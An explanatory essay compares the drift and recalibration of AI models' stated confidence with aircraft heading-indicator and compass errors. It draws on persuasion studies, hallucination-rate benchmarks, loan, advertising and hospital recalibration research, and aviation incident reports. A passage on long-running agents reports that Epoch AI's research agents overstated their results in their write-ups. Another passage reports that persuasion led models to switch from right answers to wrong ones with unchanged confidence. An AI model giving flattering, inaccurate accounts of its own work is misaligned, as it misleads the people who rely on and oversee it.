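Better evidence of change within a conversation comes from tests in which the user disagrees with the model. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (school science) and NQ (Google searches). After the model answered, the researchers tried various persuasive techniques until it changed its answer. They used another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to mark the answers.

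The researchers measured confidence in several ways, including asking the model to state it. The table shows the ECE of that stated confidence, in percentage points, before and after the first persuasion attempt.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0 → 41.7 | 15.1 → 32.1 | 41.7 → 51.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.6 → 58.2 | 20.2 → 35.5 | 33.9 → 45.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.4 → 30.9 | 15.0 → 19.8 | 48.1 → 47.4 |

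The error rose in eight of the nine cases. The average increase across the confidence measures was 10.1 points for Llama, 9.6 for Qwen and 2.9 for Gemma. GPT-3.5 Turbo may well have graded some answers incorrectly, but it graded both turns, so its mistakes are less likely to explain the difference between them.

Llama, the model Zhang and colleagues examined most closely, shifted towards overconfidence. It switched from correct answers to incorrect ones far more often than the reverse, and its confidence didn't fall accordingly. In 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose after the user's objection, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

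The conversation itself seems to cause much of this increase in error. The researchers also gave the model only the original question and computed its confidence in each later answer from the probabilities it assigned to the answer's words. For Llama, on what appear to be the TriviaQA questions, the error rose from 7.6 points at turn 1 to 8.1 at turn 2 by this method, compared with a rise from 6.4 to 26.4 when the conversation was included. A user who has been arguing with a model may therefore get a more accurate estimate by opening a new conversation and asking how likely the latest answer is to be right.

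Without the conversation, the error stayed fairly flat up to turn 5, at between 7.0 and 9.4 points. This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because each conversation ended once the model changed its answer. The later figures therefore come from a different set of cases, and turn 5 includes only those in which the model kept its answer through the first four turns.

Zhang and colleagues could predict much of the error well enough to correct it. They trained a small separate network, MTCal, to estimate confidence from the model's internal activations, with the accuracy at each turn as its target. MTCal's error was about one point lower at the second turn than at the first. When they trained it on trivia and tested it on the other two sets, it lost little accuracy. The nearest equivalent in the cockpit is the latitude nut, which offsets the heading indicator's predictable drift from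 the Earth's rotation.

The correction requires access to a model's internal activations, which companies such as OpenAI do not give to users. The persuasive messages all came from one collection, so it is unclear whether MTCal would work against other kinds of pressure. The results come from three small models and do not show how easily persuasion sways the much stronger models of late 2026. Even among these three, Gemma's error grew by less than a third as much as Llama's.

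### The same model on different questions

A change of subject can alter a model's calibration as much as an argument can. At the first turn, before any persuasion, Llama's calibration error by the word-probability measure was 6.4 points on TriviaQA and 24.1 on NQ. If a service's users moved from trivia to the kind of question people type into a search engine, its calibration error could nearly quadruple without any change to the model.

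Changing the type of question can raise or lower the error, depending on the model. Moving from trivia to school science cuts Qwen's error from 24.1 points to 12.1 but raises Gemma's from 10.2 to 15.0. Flying east or west has a similar effect on a heading indicator, but pilots have a formula for it. A team running an AI service has to measure its model's error on each type of question and know how the mix of questions is changing.

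Test-makers can cause the same kind of shift. The firm Artificial Analysis tests how often models answer factual questions correctly, answer them wrongly or decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the October 2026 version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. Anyone who plotted the scores over time without noticing the new version could have mistaken the drop for a decline in the models.

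### New versions

The Artificial Analysis test also tracks a simple kind of self-report. By answering a question instead of declining, a model in effect claims to know the answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" counts how often that claim is false when the model does not produce the correct answer:

rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is 100% for a model that always guesses and 0% for one that never answers wrongly. It has little to do with how much a model knows. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

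The rate can jump a long way when companies replace their models. The September figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the October figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figure from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Change of model | Effort setting | Rate before | Rate after |
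|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra (September, older questions) | Max | 92% | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon (October) | High | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra (October) to GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Max | 50% | 59% |

An earlier version change, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, cut the rate by 38 points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The rate therefore fell sharply in two of the four version changes and rose by a smaller amount in the other two. Nobody could have predicted the next change in the rate from the previous one, in the way a pilot can predict a gyro's next correction from the last.

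Models that knew more did not reliably guess less either. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, ten percentage points more than Argon, but its rate of guessing was nearly three times as high. GPT-6 Astra improved in both accuracy and guessing.

The effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers, also affects the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium, so changing that one setting makes as large a difference as switching between Carbon and its predecessor. Effort settings also complicate comparisons between companies. "High" was the top setting for Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), whereas the OpenAI figures are for a setting called "max". Still, the gap between Argon's 4% and GPT-6 Astra's 50% is far larger than the effect of effort on Carbon.

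A new version of a model is like a new gyro in the instrument panel. The old corrections no longer apply, however recent the last check. But the team knows when the change happens, so it can check the new model's self-reports before relying on them. A change of effort setting calls for the same precaution.

Published figures can also change while the model stays the same. Fortune (2026) reported that archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave its hallucination rate as 4.2% in the early afternoon of release day and 2% by 5:20 p.m. The same edit lowered the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already months old, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of performance. Five days later Artificial Analysis put Astra's rate at 51%, so the two organisations were evidently measuring different things under the same name. A team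 that compared one organisation's old figure with the other's new one would wrongly conclude that the model had drifted a great deal.

### Errors that stay put

A model's tendency to guess looks like a fixed bias as long as the version and the setting stay the same. GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate at max effort was 51% on the older set of questions in September and 50% on the newer set in October. Scores on the test's public and private questions also agree closely, with a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models and an average difference of 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

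A single correction is therefore enough. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has a rate of 50% and a net score of 48 (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), so it gets about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, and declines or only partly answers the rest. About one in five of its full answers is wrong, compared with about one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon.

A user who asks Opus 5.5 similar questions can apply that discount from the first day. Measuring the rate again every week would add little except sampling error. The discount doesn't show which answers are wrong.

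### Accounts of finished work

AI agents that work for hours also make claims about what they have achieved. In an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper they had never seen. They could spend thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. The agents' write-ups overstated their results.

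This is good evidence that such accounts can be wrong in a way that makes the agent look better, but it isn't evidence of drift, because a write-up at the end of a project gives only one reading. Similarly, a pilot who compared the heading indicator with the compass only on landing could not tell whether a 10° error had built up during the flight or had been there at take-off.

Researchers could test for drift by having an agent report its best result every hour and comparing each report with the measured score in the log. A widening gap would suggest drift, while a constant gap would suggest a fixed bias.

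There is reason to expect some drift, at least when an agent keeps a running summary and works from it. If the agent reports every step as a success, and each report independently has a 3% chance of being false, the chance that the summary contains at least one false claim is 26% after 10 steps and 78% after 50. The summary becomes less reliable because the mistakes stay in it, even though the agent's error rate doesn't change.

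A gyro's heading error builds up in much the same way. Checking the agent's summary against the log every 10 steps and striking out the false claims would keep the chance of an error from rising above 26%. The 3% is only an illustration, and real mistakes may not follow such a regular pattern. One false claim can lead to others, for example if later work relies on a test that never ran, and the error would then grow faster. An agent might also notice and correct some of its own mistakes.

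Agents also differ in how well they judge the precision of their own results. Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes an experiment in which an agent measures the thermal properties of an unknown material and reports each value with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95 times in 100. The agent can use a simulator, but isn't told if the simulator leaves out some of the physics. When the simulator did, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at default settings. The Claude 5.5 models were reliable only at their highest reasoning setting. An agent that relies on a faulty simulator can report a narrow interval around the wrong value, and spending more time on the task will not widen it.

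### Which of these errors behave like a gyro's?

Pilots can manage a gyro's steady drift because it has a known direction, grows at a fairly constant rate and follows a formula. The table compares the AI cases on those three points.

| Source of error | Direction | Growth | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral follow-up questions | Down for one model, unclear for two | Not established | None shown |
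| A user who argues back | Mostly towards greater error | A jump after one message | Good enough for a trained correction |
| Different questions | Either way, depending on the model | As fast as use changes | Only with measurements for each type of question |
| A new version or setting | Either way | A single jump | Known date, unknown size |
| A fixed bias | Constant | None | Good after one careful measurement |
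| A running summary of a long task | Probably towards overstatement | Expected to grow with each step | Good if the rate of false claims is known |

The running summary is the closest match to a heading indicator's drift, but the growth of its error is so far an inference from how such summaries work, not something measured over time. Persuasion has much better evidence and shifts reports in a fairly consistent direction, but it acts suddenly, more like a knock to the instrument than slow precession. If a user objected at turn 2, a check every 20 turns would come too late.

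None of these errors grows simply because time passes, so there is little reason to check a single model at fixed time intervals. It would make more sense to check after a set number of steps in a long task, after a user has pressed the model to change its answer, and whenever the model's version or effort setting changes. Regularly scheduled checks are better suited to catching the effects of gradual changes in what people ask, which can affect a predictor that stays in use for months or years.

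## Does recalibrating a model at regular intervals work?

Lenders, advertisers and hospitals keep predictive models in use for months or years, and researchers have tested regular recalibration more thoroughly on these models than on language models. Recalibration usually helped when a model's error was large and conditions stayed much the same until the next check. It sometimes made an already well-calibrated model worse.

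### How to fit a correction

Every common method takes a batch of predictions whose outcomes are known and fits a curve that turns the stated probabilities into ones that match those outcomes. Two of the three main methods work with odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% has odds of 4. Its log odds are the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39.

Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by one number, adds another, and converts the result back to a probability, which gives an S-shaped logistic curve. The two numbers are fitted to make the observed outcomes most likely. Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a single number, the temperature T. If T is above 1, every probability moves towards 50%. This one-number correction worked well for Guo and colleagues.

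Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve, only that a higher stated probability should never be corrected to a value below that of a lower one. It starts with the share of correct answers at each confidence level. Wherever a higher level has a lower share than the level beneath it, the method pools the two and gives both the average. The result is a step function that never decreases.

Suppose a team grades 400 answers from an overconfident model, 100 at each of four levels of confidence. The last three columns show the value each method would substitute for the stated confidence.

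| Stated confidence | Correct out of 100 | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 55% | 57% | 58% |
| 70% | 56 | 60% | 61% | 58% |
| 80% | 68 | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| 90% | 75 | 75% | 74% | 75% |

The best temperature here is 2, which halves the log odds. This is the same as taking the square root of the odds, so 90% (odds of 9) becomes 75% (odds of 3). Isotonic regression pools the 60% and 70% levels because the model did worse at 70% than at 60%.

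Temperature or Platt scaling reduces the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 percentage points to under 3, and isotonic regression reduces it to zero. The zero is misleading because isotonic regression fits a step function to the random variation in this sample as well as to the real pattern. With 100 answers at each confidence level, each measured share of correct answers has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the corrections must be tested on new answers to find out which is best.

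None of the recalibration methods does much to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For these 400 answers, the AUC before recalibration is 0.578, where 0.5 is chance. Temperature and Platt scaling don't change it, because they keep the answers in the same order. Isotonic regression ties the two lowest levels, which raises it to 0.584. Recalibration would therefore give almost no help to a user deciding which answers to double-check.

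If a model's confidence hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, the best rising curve for recalibrating it is nearly flat. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, tested a small Llama model whose stated confidence had an AUC of 0.510, where 0.5 is chance. Platt and temperature scaling compressed its confidence into a range of about 44% to 56%. The resulting confidence was well calibrated but was little help in judging any particular answer.

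### Nine years of loans

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared scheduled recalibration with alternatives on 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 to predict which borrowers would default, then tested four policies on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. One policy left the model unchanged. Another refitted an isotonic correction every year on the previous year's loans. A third retrained the whole model every year on the latest three years of loans.

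The fourth policy acted only when the mix of borrowers and loans had changed by more than a set amount. After a moderate change, it recalibrated the model if the calibration error was also high, and after a severe change, it retrained the model. Over the nine years, it retrained once and recalibrated twice.

| Policy | Average ECE, in points | AUC | Volatility | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
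| No action | 3.5 | 0.608 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 2.6 | 0.608 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 2.5 | 0.661 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Action triggered by measured drift | 3.2 | 0.641 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration removed about a quarter of the calibration error. It achieved 87% of the improvement that yearly retraining did, at a fifth of the cost. As expected, it did not improve the ranking of borrowers, but retraining did.

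Yearly recalibration was also the least steady policy. It scored worse than doing nothing in the volatility column, which adds the average year-to-year changes in AUC and ECE. Each correction fitted the previous year's loans, so the error was lower on average but varied more from year to year. A lender that bases its approval rules on the model's probabilities might prefer a slightly larger but steadier error.

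The triggered policy was the least volatile, but the uncertainty ranges for volatility overlap across all four policies. Its calibration was only a little better than with no action. A similar version that recalibrated once instead of twice had an average ECE of 2.6 points, so the extra recalibration seems to have done more harm than good. The triggered policy also benefited from hindsight, because Rahman and Tabassum chose its drift thresholds using the same nine years on which they tested it.

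The costs are assumptions too, at 1 unit for a recalibration and 5 for retraining. At those rates, the triggered policy's one retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7 units, not 12. The extra 5 may be for the initial training, which isn't counted for the first two policies. Without those 5 units, acting on measured drift would cost less than recalibrating every year.

The experiment also assumes each year's defaults are known in time to correct the next year's predictions. Most loans run for several years, so a real lender would have to use older outcomes or wait.

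### Ten days of advertisements

Advertisers learn the outcome much sooner, because people usually click on an ad soon after seeing it or not at all. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, studied models that predict the click-through rate (CTR), the share of views that lead to a click. The data covered 40 million views over ten days in October 2014. Liu trained three models on five days of data and tested them on the next four, then moved both periods forward by a day and repeated the process.

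The calibration error didn't grow as the test days got further from the training data, although Liu had expected it to, as a gyro's error grows after a reset. The table shows the results for the simplest model, a logistic regression, after the first training period. Figures are in percentage points, and a negative bias means the predictions were too low. Liu fitted each correction on the six hours just before the test period.

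| Test day | Bias on the day | Bias in the six fitting hours | ECE before | ECE after Platt scaling | ECE after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October | −0.44 | −0.33 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 27 October | −0.80 | −0.74 | 1.18 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| 28 October | −0.31 | −0.36 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 1.12 |
| 29 October | +0.31 | −0.71 | 0.54 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

The error peaked on the second day and was lowest on the fourth, when the bias also changed sign. On the evening of 28 October the predictions had been too low, so Platt scaling raised them. The next day the predictions were already too high before correction, and Platt scaling doubled the error.

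Liu applied 48 such corrections across all models, days and methods. Between 14 and 17 of them made calibration worse, depending on the random seed used in training. The largest improvements, of up to 61%, all came where the initial error was fairly large, though a large initial error didn't guarantee an improvement.

Resetting a heading indicator does harm when the compass is wrong. Here the reference was nearly perfect, since each correction used at least 600,000 views with recorded outcomes. The problem was that an evening's views did not predict the whole of the next day well.

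Fitting on the previous 12 hours instead of six cut the number of harmful corrections from 13–17 out of 36 to 3–5. This comparison leaves out the first day after each training period. Fitting on 24 hours raised the number to 9–11. Sample size explains little of this. When Liu cut the 12-hour sample to the number of views in a single hour, the smaller sample still gave 88% of the full sample's improvement over fitting on one hour.

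A team that checks a language model may have the same problem. If the team marks 400 answers from one Monday morning, the formula for sampling error will overstate the check's precision, because people may ask different things on a Saturday.

As a safeguard, Liu tested a rule that skips the correction when the error in the fitting hours is small. Liu tuned the rule on the first training period and found no detectable benefit on the second, because the error in the fitting hours was only weakly related to the error on the following day. Refitting on 12 hours of data took a second or two, so computing time was not the obstacle.

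These results cover ten days of one company's traffic, and the two test periods overlap. The errors were also small, around one percentage point, and correcting them changed profits in a simulated auction by less than 0.3% in either direction.

### Waiting for a signal

A team can watch the outcomes and recalibrate when they no longer fit the predictions, rather than at fixed intervals. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects the mismatch by adding up small pieces of evidence. E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954, and factories use it to detect slight, lasting changes in a process. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) adapted it to calibration in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*.

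The user first decides what kind of miscalibration would matter, for example that the true odds of a correct answer have fallen to half the stated odds. Each outcome then gets a score:

score = ln(probability of this outcome if the odds have halved ÷ probability of this outcome if the model is calibrated)

The chart adds each score to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative:

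new total = max(0, old total + score)

If a model states 80% confidence, its stated odds of being right are 4 to 1. Halving them to 2 to 1 would make the true probability 67%. To compare these two probabilities, a right answer scores ln(0.667/0.8) = −0.18 and a wrong one scores ln(0.333/0.2) = +0.51. Starting from zero, the sequence wrong, right, wrong, wrong takes the total to 0.51, 0.33, 0.84 and 1.35. The score averages −0.04 per answer if the model is calibrated, so the total keeps returning to zero. If the odds have halved, the average is +0.05 and the total climbs.

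The chart signals when the total passes a limit. To set the limit, a computer simulates thousands of sets of outcomes for a perfectly calibrated model and finds a level that the total would rarely exceed. In one set of simulations, Franck and colleagues allowed a 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each step. A chart set to detect doubled odds then gave a false alarm about once every 234 predictions, and took about 37 predictions on average to detect a real doubling. A higher limit would reduce false alarms but slow detection.

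Detection is this quick only when the change is large. Halving the odds lowers 80% to 67%, and a chart would take much longer to detect a fall from 80% to 77%. Detection also takes longer if people mark only some of the answers. Detecting halved odds took 38 outcomes on average, and a team that marks one answer in 50 would need about 1,900 answers to collect that many.

Franck and colleagues also tested the chart on a network that sorts pictures into vehicles and animals. They left birds and aeroplanes out of its training and calibration data. The chart gave no signal during the first 3,500 pictures, which included no birds or aeroplanes. Birds and aeroplanes then made up half the pictures, and the chart signalled at the 33rd picture after the change. Only two of the four charts they tried detected the change, because each is designed to detect one kind of miscalibration. A team that doesn't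 know how its model will go wrong therefore needs several charts.

After a signal, they recommend finding out why the predictions went wrong before refitting the correction, even though refitting straight away is easy. In the picture test, for example, the model needed to learn about birds and aeroplanes. This advice resembles the pilot's rule about unusually large corrections.

### Evidence from hospitals

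Medical models drift slowly, in a way that ordinary performance measures can miss. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models ranked patients by risk about as well at the end as at the start, but their probabilities moved away from the real rates, partly because the injury's overall frequency changed. If a disease becomes twice as common, a model may still rank the right patients highest while understating everyone's risk.

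According to *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, every updating strategy tested worked better than leaving the model unchanged. Simple recalibration did at least as well as refitting the whole model, which often needed much more data. The length of the interval between updates made little difference.

*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, however, includes a simulation with a constant event rate, in which the updated models ended up slightly further from perfect calibration than the one that was never updated. Similarly, resetting a heading indicator that has not drifted can only add the compass's error. When the simulated event rate rose or fell steadily, the model that was never updated moved further from perfect calibration at each step.

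*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a COVID-19 project in New York City whose models predicted whether patients would be alive 28 days after admission. After every 500 new patients, the software checked calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated a model only if the error passed a threshold. The updated models always did better than the originals, but treatments and survival rates were changing so fast that almost any reasonable updating would probably have helped.

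All these checks need outcomes, which may take months to arrive. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI in use, suggests checking calibration periodically with whatever is available, such as outcomes for some patients or earlier events associated with the outcome. Guan and colleagues also describe methods that use no outcomes. One summarises the new patients, for example by their average predicted risk, and estimates from past experience how well calibrated the model is likely to be. Others raise an alarm when the spread of the model's predictions changes.

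Such methods can detect a change in the kinds of patients arriving, but not a new treatment that halves the death rate among the same kinds of patients. The model would go on making the same predictions, so the error would show up only in the patients' outcomes.

### Do these results extend to language models?

Language models are harder to recalibrate than click or loan models, which predict one kind of event and need nobody to judge whether it happened. A language model answers questions on any subject, and someone usually has to mark the answers. But its calibration errors are often 10 points or more, compared with about one point in the advertising study, so the first correction has far more error to remove and small inaccuracies in it matter less.

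A correction fitted to a language model under one set of conditions can also work less well under another. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tests this on Laya, a decision model for text. Putting the text in capital letters raised Laya's calibration error from 17 points to 26. A correction fitted on ordinary text reduced the error to 16.9, while one fitted on the capitalized text reduced it to 11.6, so the old correction gave 63% of the improvement that refitting did. For a fine-tuned model in the same test, the figure was only 38%. The paper recommends refitting whenever the source of the text changes.

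Refitting may not take many answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Li and Yang in which 50 marked examples from the new conditions were enough to recover most of the lost calibration. The sampling error in a batch that small is tolerable when correcting an error of 20 points but too large when correcting a drift of 3 points.

Recalibrating a model on only the latest data can leave it badly calibrated if it does several kinds of work. *Continual Calibration* (2026) tested a Llama model trained on a series of tasks. The system gave a set of possible answers that was supposed to contain the right one a fixed share of the time. When the threshold for including an answer was refitted on the newest task alone, the system fell short of that target by 12.8 percentage points. Using data from all the tasks cut the shortfall to 5.6 points, and fitting a separate threshold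 for each task came within 0.7 points of the best achievable result.

*MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) updates the correction to a language model's stated confidence after every marked answer. The method sorts answers into three confidence bands and keeps running averages of confidence and accuracy in each. If answers in the top band average 90% confidence but only 60% are right, it multiplies new confidence values in that band by 0.67. Each new outcome has a weight of 4% in the running average, which is equivalent to a Kalman filter with a fixed gain of 0.04. When accuracy is steady, the running average is about as noisy as a simple average of 49 answers, so the method blends in data from the model's other bands when a band has few answers.

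Armstrong proves that giving failures more weight than successes, even out of caution, biases the estimate. If failures counted double, a model that was right 80% of the time would appear to be right only 67% of the time.

Armstrong tested the method by changing the type of question but not the models, and compared it with five other corrections that also updated continuously. After two changes involving coding tasks, the method had a lower calibration error than all five. After one change involving question answering, it had a lower error than four of them, and the comparison with the fifth was inconclusive.

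The corrections also helped in choosing between models. Correcting each model's confidence with its own rising curve keeps that model's answers in the same order but can change how they rank against other models' answers. On one coding test, models with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate. On two of three coding tests, weighting the models' votes by corrected rather than raw confidence raised accuracy by 4.3 and 14.0 points.

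Hedna and colleagues tested a trigger for recalibration that needs no marked answers. Their system tracks how uncertain a model is about its next word and uses a method closely related to the CUSUM chart to detect a change in the questions. It then retrains the model's stated confidence on the next 50 questions. The reference for this retraining is the probability the model gives when asked whether its own answer is correct.

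For the small Llama model, adjusting only when triggered cut the calibration error from 17.0 points to 5.0 over 2,000 questions. Adjusting continuously cut it to 4.7, but the triggered method trained on only a quarter of the questions. When the reference was instead the agreement among ten of the model's own answers, the error rose to 43.2 points. In three of the four models tested, the method also made confidence a worse guide to which answers were right.

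Each new version of a model needs a new check using answers marked right or wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines several updates that could raise average accuracy while making some answers worse. No single signal available without marking, including the new model's confidence, reliably identified those answers. Some corrections may carry over between versions, however. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), researchers trained one confidence estimator on several versions of a model, which helped it detect differences in the versions' knowledge.

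None of these experiments compares recalibration schedules, such as weekly and monthly, for a language model in public use. Companies also publish little that would help outsiders choose one. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveys the reports that accompanied major models after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and finds no calibration measurements in any it lists.

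### Clearing the conversation on a schedule

The simplest way to reset a model within a conversation is to start again. *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on tasks that a simulated user revealed one piece at a time. Models are much less accurate on tasks given this way than on tasks given all at once. The system resets when the model's uncertainty about its next word rises sharply from one reply to the next. The model then rewrites everything the user has said as a single request, and a copy with no memory of the conversation answers it.

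With these resets, GPT-4o's average score rose from 51.4 to 75.6, close to the 79.2 it achieved when it received each task in one message. The researchers also compared the trigger with a fixed schedule of one reset every five messages, using Llama 3.1 8B. On database questions, the trigger raised accuracy by 40 points and the schedule by 26, but the trigger caused more than twice as many resets. On a task that involved calling other software, the trigger gained 12.5 points and the schedule 8.5, and the trigger caused fewer resets. With only 50 questions per task, that four-point difference could easily be chance.

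Resetting more often did not always help. When the researchers lowered the threshold so that any rise in uncertainty caused a reset, the results were the same or worse, perhaps because each rewrite can lose details of the request. Resetting too rarely also gave worse results.

These tests measured accuracy, not whether stated confidence matched it. The closest evidence on confidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that Llama's calibration error after an argument was much smaller when they left the conversation out. That supports clearing the conversation after a dispute, but doesn't show how often to do it otherwise. The right interval probably varies widely between models. In Khalid and colleagues' main tests, Llama's uncertainty triggered a reset about once every five messages, and GPT-4o's about once every 51.

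## How can anyone tell when the reference is wrong?

Resetting helps only if the reference is more accurate than the reading it replaces, and nobody can tell that from the two readings alone. Pilots can trust a magnetic compass because other people have already measured most of its errors against something more accurate. Errors in a reference are harder to detect when nobody has listed them, or when nothing more accurate exists to check it against.

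### The errors pilots know about

A compass points to magnetic north, which in most places differs from true north by an angle called variation. In the FAA's examples, variation is 10° west around Washington, D.C., and 14° east around Los Angeles. To fly true south, a pilot steers 190° near Washington and 166° near Los Angeles. Variation causes little trouble because charts show it and it is the same on every heading.

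Deviation is compass error caused by the aircraft's own metal parts and electric currents. It changes with heading because the aircraft's magnetic field turns with the aircraft while the Earth's does not. A single correction is therefore not enough, so mechanics check a series of headings when they swing a compass.

They usually do this on a compass rose, a set of lines on a part of the airport with little magnetic interference. One screw corrects the compass on easterly and westerly headings, and another corrects it on northerly and southerly ones. Two adjustments cannot remove the error on every heading, so pilots still need the correction card. If the card lists a correction of −2° for a magnetic course of 190°, the pilot steers 188°.

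The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand tells instructors that the corrections on a compass correction card are generally too small to matter in practice. The card is still worth checking because it is the only sign that someone has swung the compass and found no excessive error. But it has an expiry date, and it doesn't account for errors caused by objects such as headphones placed beside the compass.

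The remaining errors come from dip, the slope of the Earth's magnetic field relative to the ground away from the magnetic equator. Makers weight the compass card to keep it level, but when the aircraft banks or changes speed, the card tilts and the vertical part of the field turns it. In the northern hemisphere, the FAA's rule of thumb is to stop a turn onto north early by 15° plus half the latitude, which is 35° at 40° north. A turn onto south must continue past south by the same amount. Speeding up on an easterly or westerly heading makes the compass show a false turn towards north.

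All of this is reversed in the southern hemisphere. Pilots in New Zealand learn to keep turning until about 30° past north, so a pilot who used the northern rule there would end up more than 60° off the intended heading. A well-tested correction can make an error much worse when it is used outside the conditions it was developed for.

### Steel under a taxiway

On 31 October 2006, a Hawker 800XP jet was waiting at a holding point at London City Airport before a flight to Brussels. Red flags on both pilots' displays warned that the heading data were invalid. The pilots had heard of this fault occurring at the airport and attributed it to metal in the taxiway's foundations. The flags disappeared when the aircraft lined up on the runway, and the pilots took off.

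In the air, the crew could not steer with the autopilot because the markers for selecting a heading would not move. The two main displays differed by 60°, and the standby instrument read 15° less than the first. The crew could not follow the departure route, so they asked to return. They switched both displays to the first heading system, which took another ten minutes to work normally. Controllers guided them back by radar.

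The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2008) traced the fault to the holding area, which stands on concrete piles cased in steel from an old oil pipeline. The airport occupies a former dock, and disused railway lines and the stumps of iron bollards lie beneath the holding area. Surveyors who took a compass round the area found errors of up to 97°, and in some spots the needle pointed straight up or down.

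The jet's gyros were slaved to magnetic sensors under the wingtips, which realign such gyros at about 3° a minute, so an aircraft that taxies across the steel picks up hardly any error, but one that waits there for ten minutes can pick up 30° on each side. At this holding point the errors on the two sides are in opposite directions, which would account for the 60° difference. The gyros need up to ten minutes to recover after the aircraft leaves. The flags probably cleared because the sensors were in a normal field again, while the gyros still held the error from the steel.

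People had suggested several other causes before anyone surveyed the ground. Air traffic reports blamed pilots for not following their routes. One crew blamed a passenger's mobile phone, because their headings returned to normal after he switched it off. The Civil Aviation Authority first investigated a radio beacon. All these explanations fitted the fact that aircraft were off course.

An AAIB investigator later watched several departures from the flight deck of another Hawker. At the start of one take-off, on a runway heading of 275°, the left display showed 268°, the right 277° and the standby compass 261°. Pilots following the aircraft's checklist use the standby compass, in straight and level flight, to find out which main display is wrong. The same check on the runway would have misled them, because the standby compass was closer to the left display although the right one was more accurate.

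The runway's heading was a better reference because steel under the taxiway cannot change it. The company that operated most of the affected jets based a new procedure on this. If either display is more than 6° from the runway heading, the pilot switches that gyro to free mode, turns the display to the runway heading and switches back to slaved mode. The company also forbade take-off until both displays were correct.

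### A gyro left in free mode

The opposite mistake caused trouble at Brisbane on 3 September 2014. At about 2.15 a.m. a Fairchild Metro took off for Sydney's Bankstown Airport with freight and one pilot. Engineers had serviced the aircraft that day and left the gyro for the captain's main heading display in free mode, and the display read about 50° to the left of the actual heading. The second heading system, on the co-pilot's side, was slaved and correct.

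According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Navigation event involving a Fairchild SA227 aircraft, VH-UUO* (2016), the pilot should have found the error by comparing the display with the runway heading. The pilot probably missed this check. An engineer had interrupted the pilot's preparations to correct some paperwork, the pilot felt rushed, and the aircraft rolled onto the runway and took off without stopping.

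At about 200 feet, the pilot noticed that the heading display showed a turn while the aircraft was flying straight. The instrument that shows pitch and bank also seemed to bounce, probably because of an intermittent fault. The pilot switched to the co-pilot's instruments but kept looking back at the faulty ones, and became disoriented over a dark sea with no visible horizon. The aircraft landed safely back at Brisbane about eight minutes after take-off.

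The pilot suspected an electrical fault because three symptoms seemed to fit one: the heading error, a generator that had needed three resets before the flight, and a controller's report that the aircraft was not transmitting its altitude. But the engineers had also left the altitude switch off. The heading error and the missing altitude both came from the way they had left the cockpit, not from the electrical supply.

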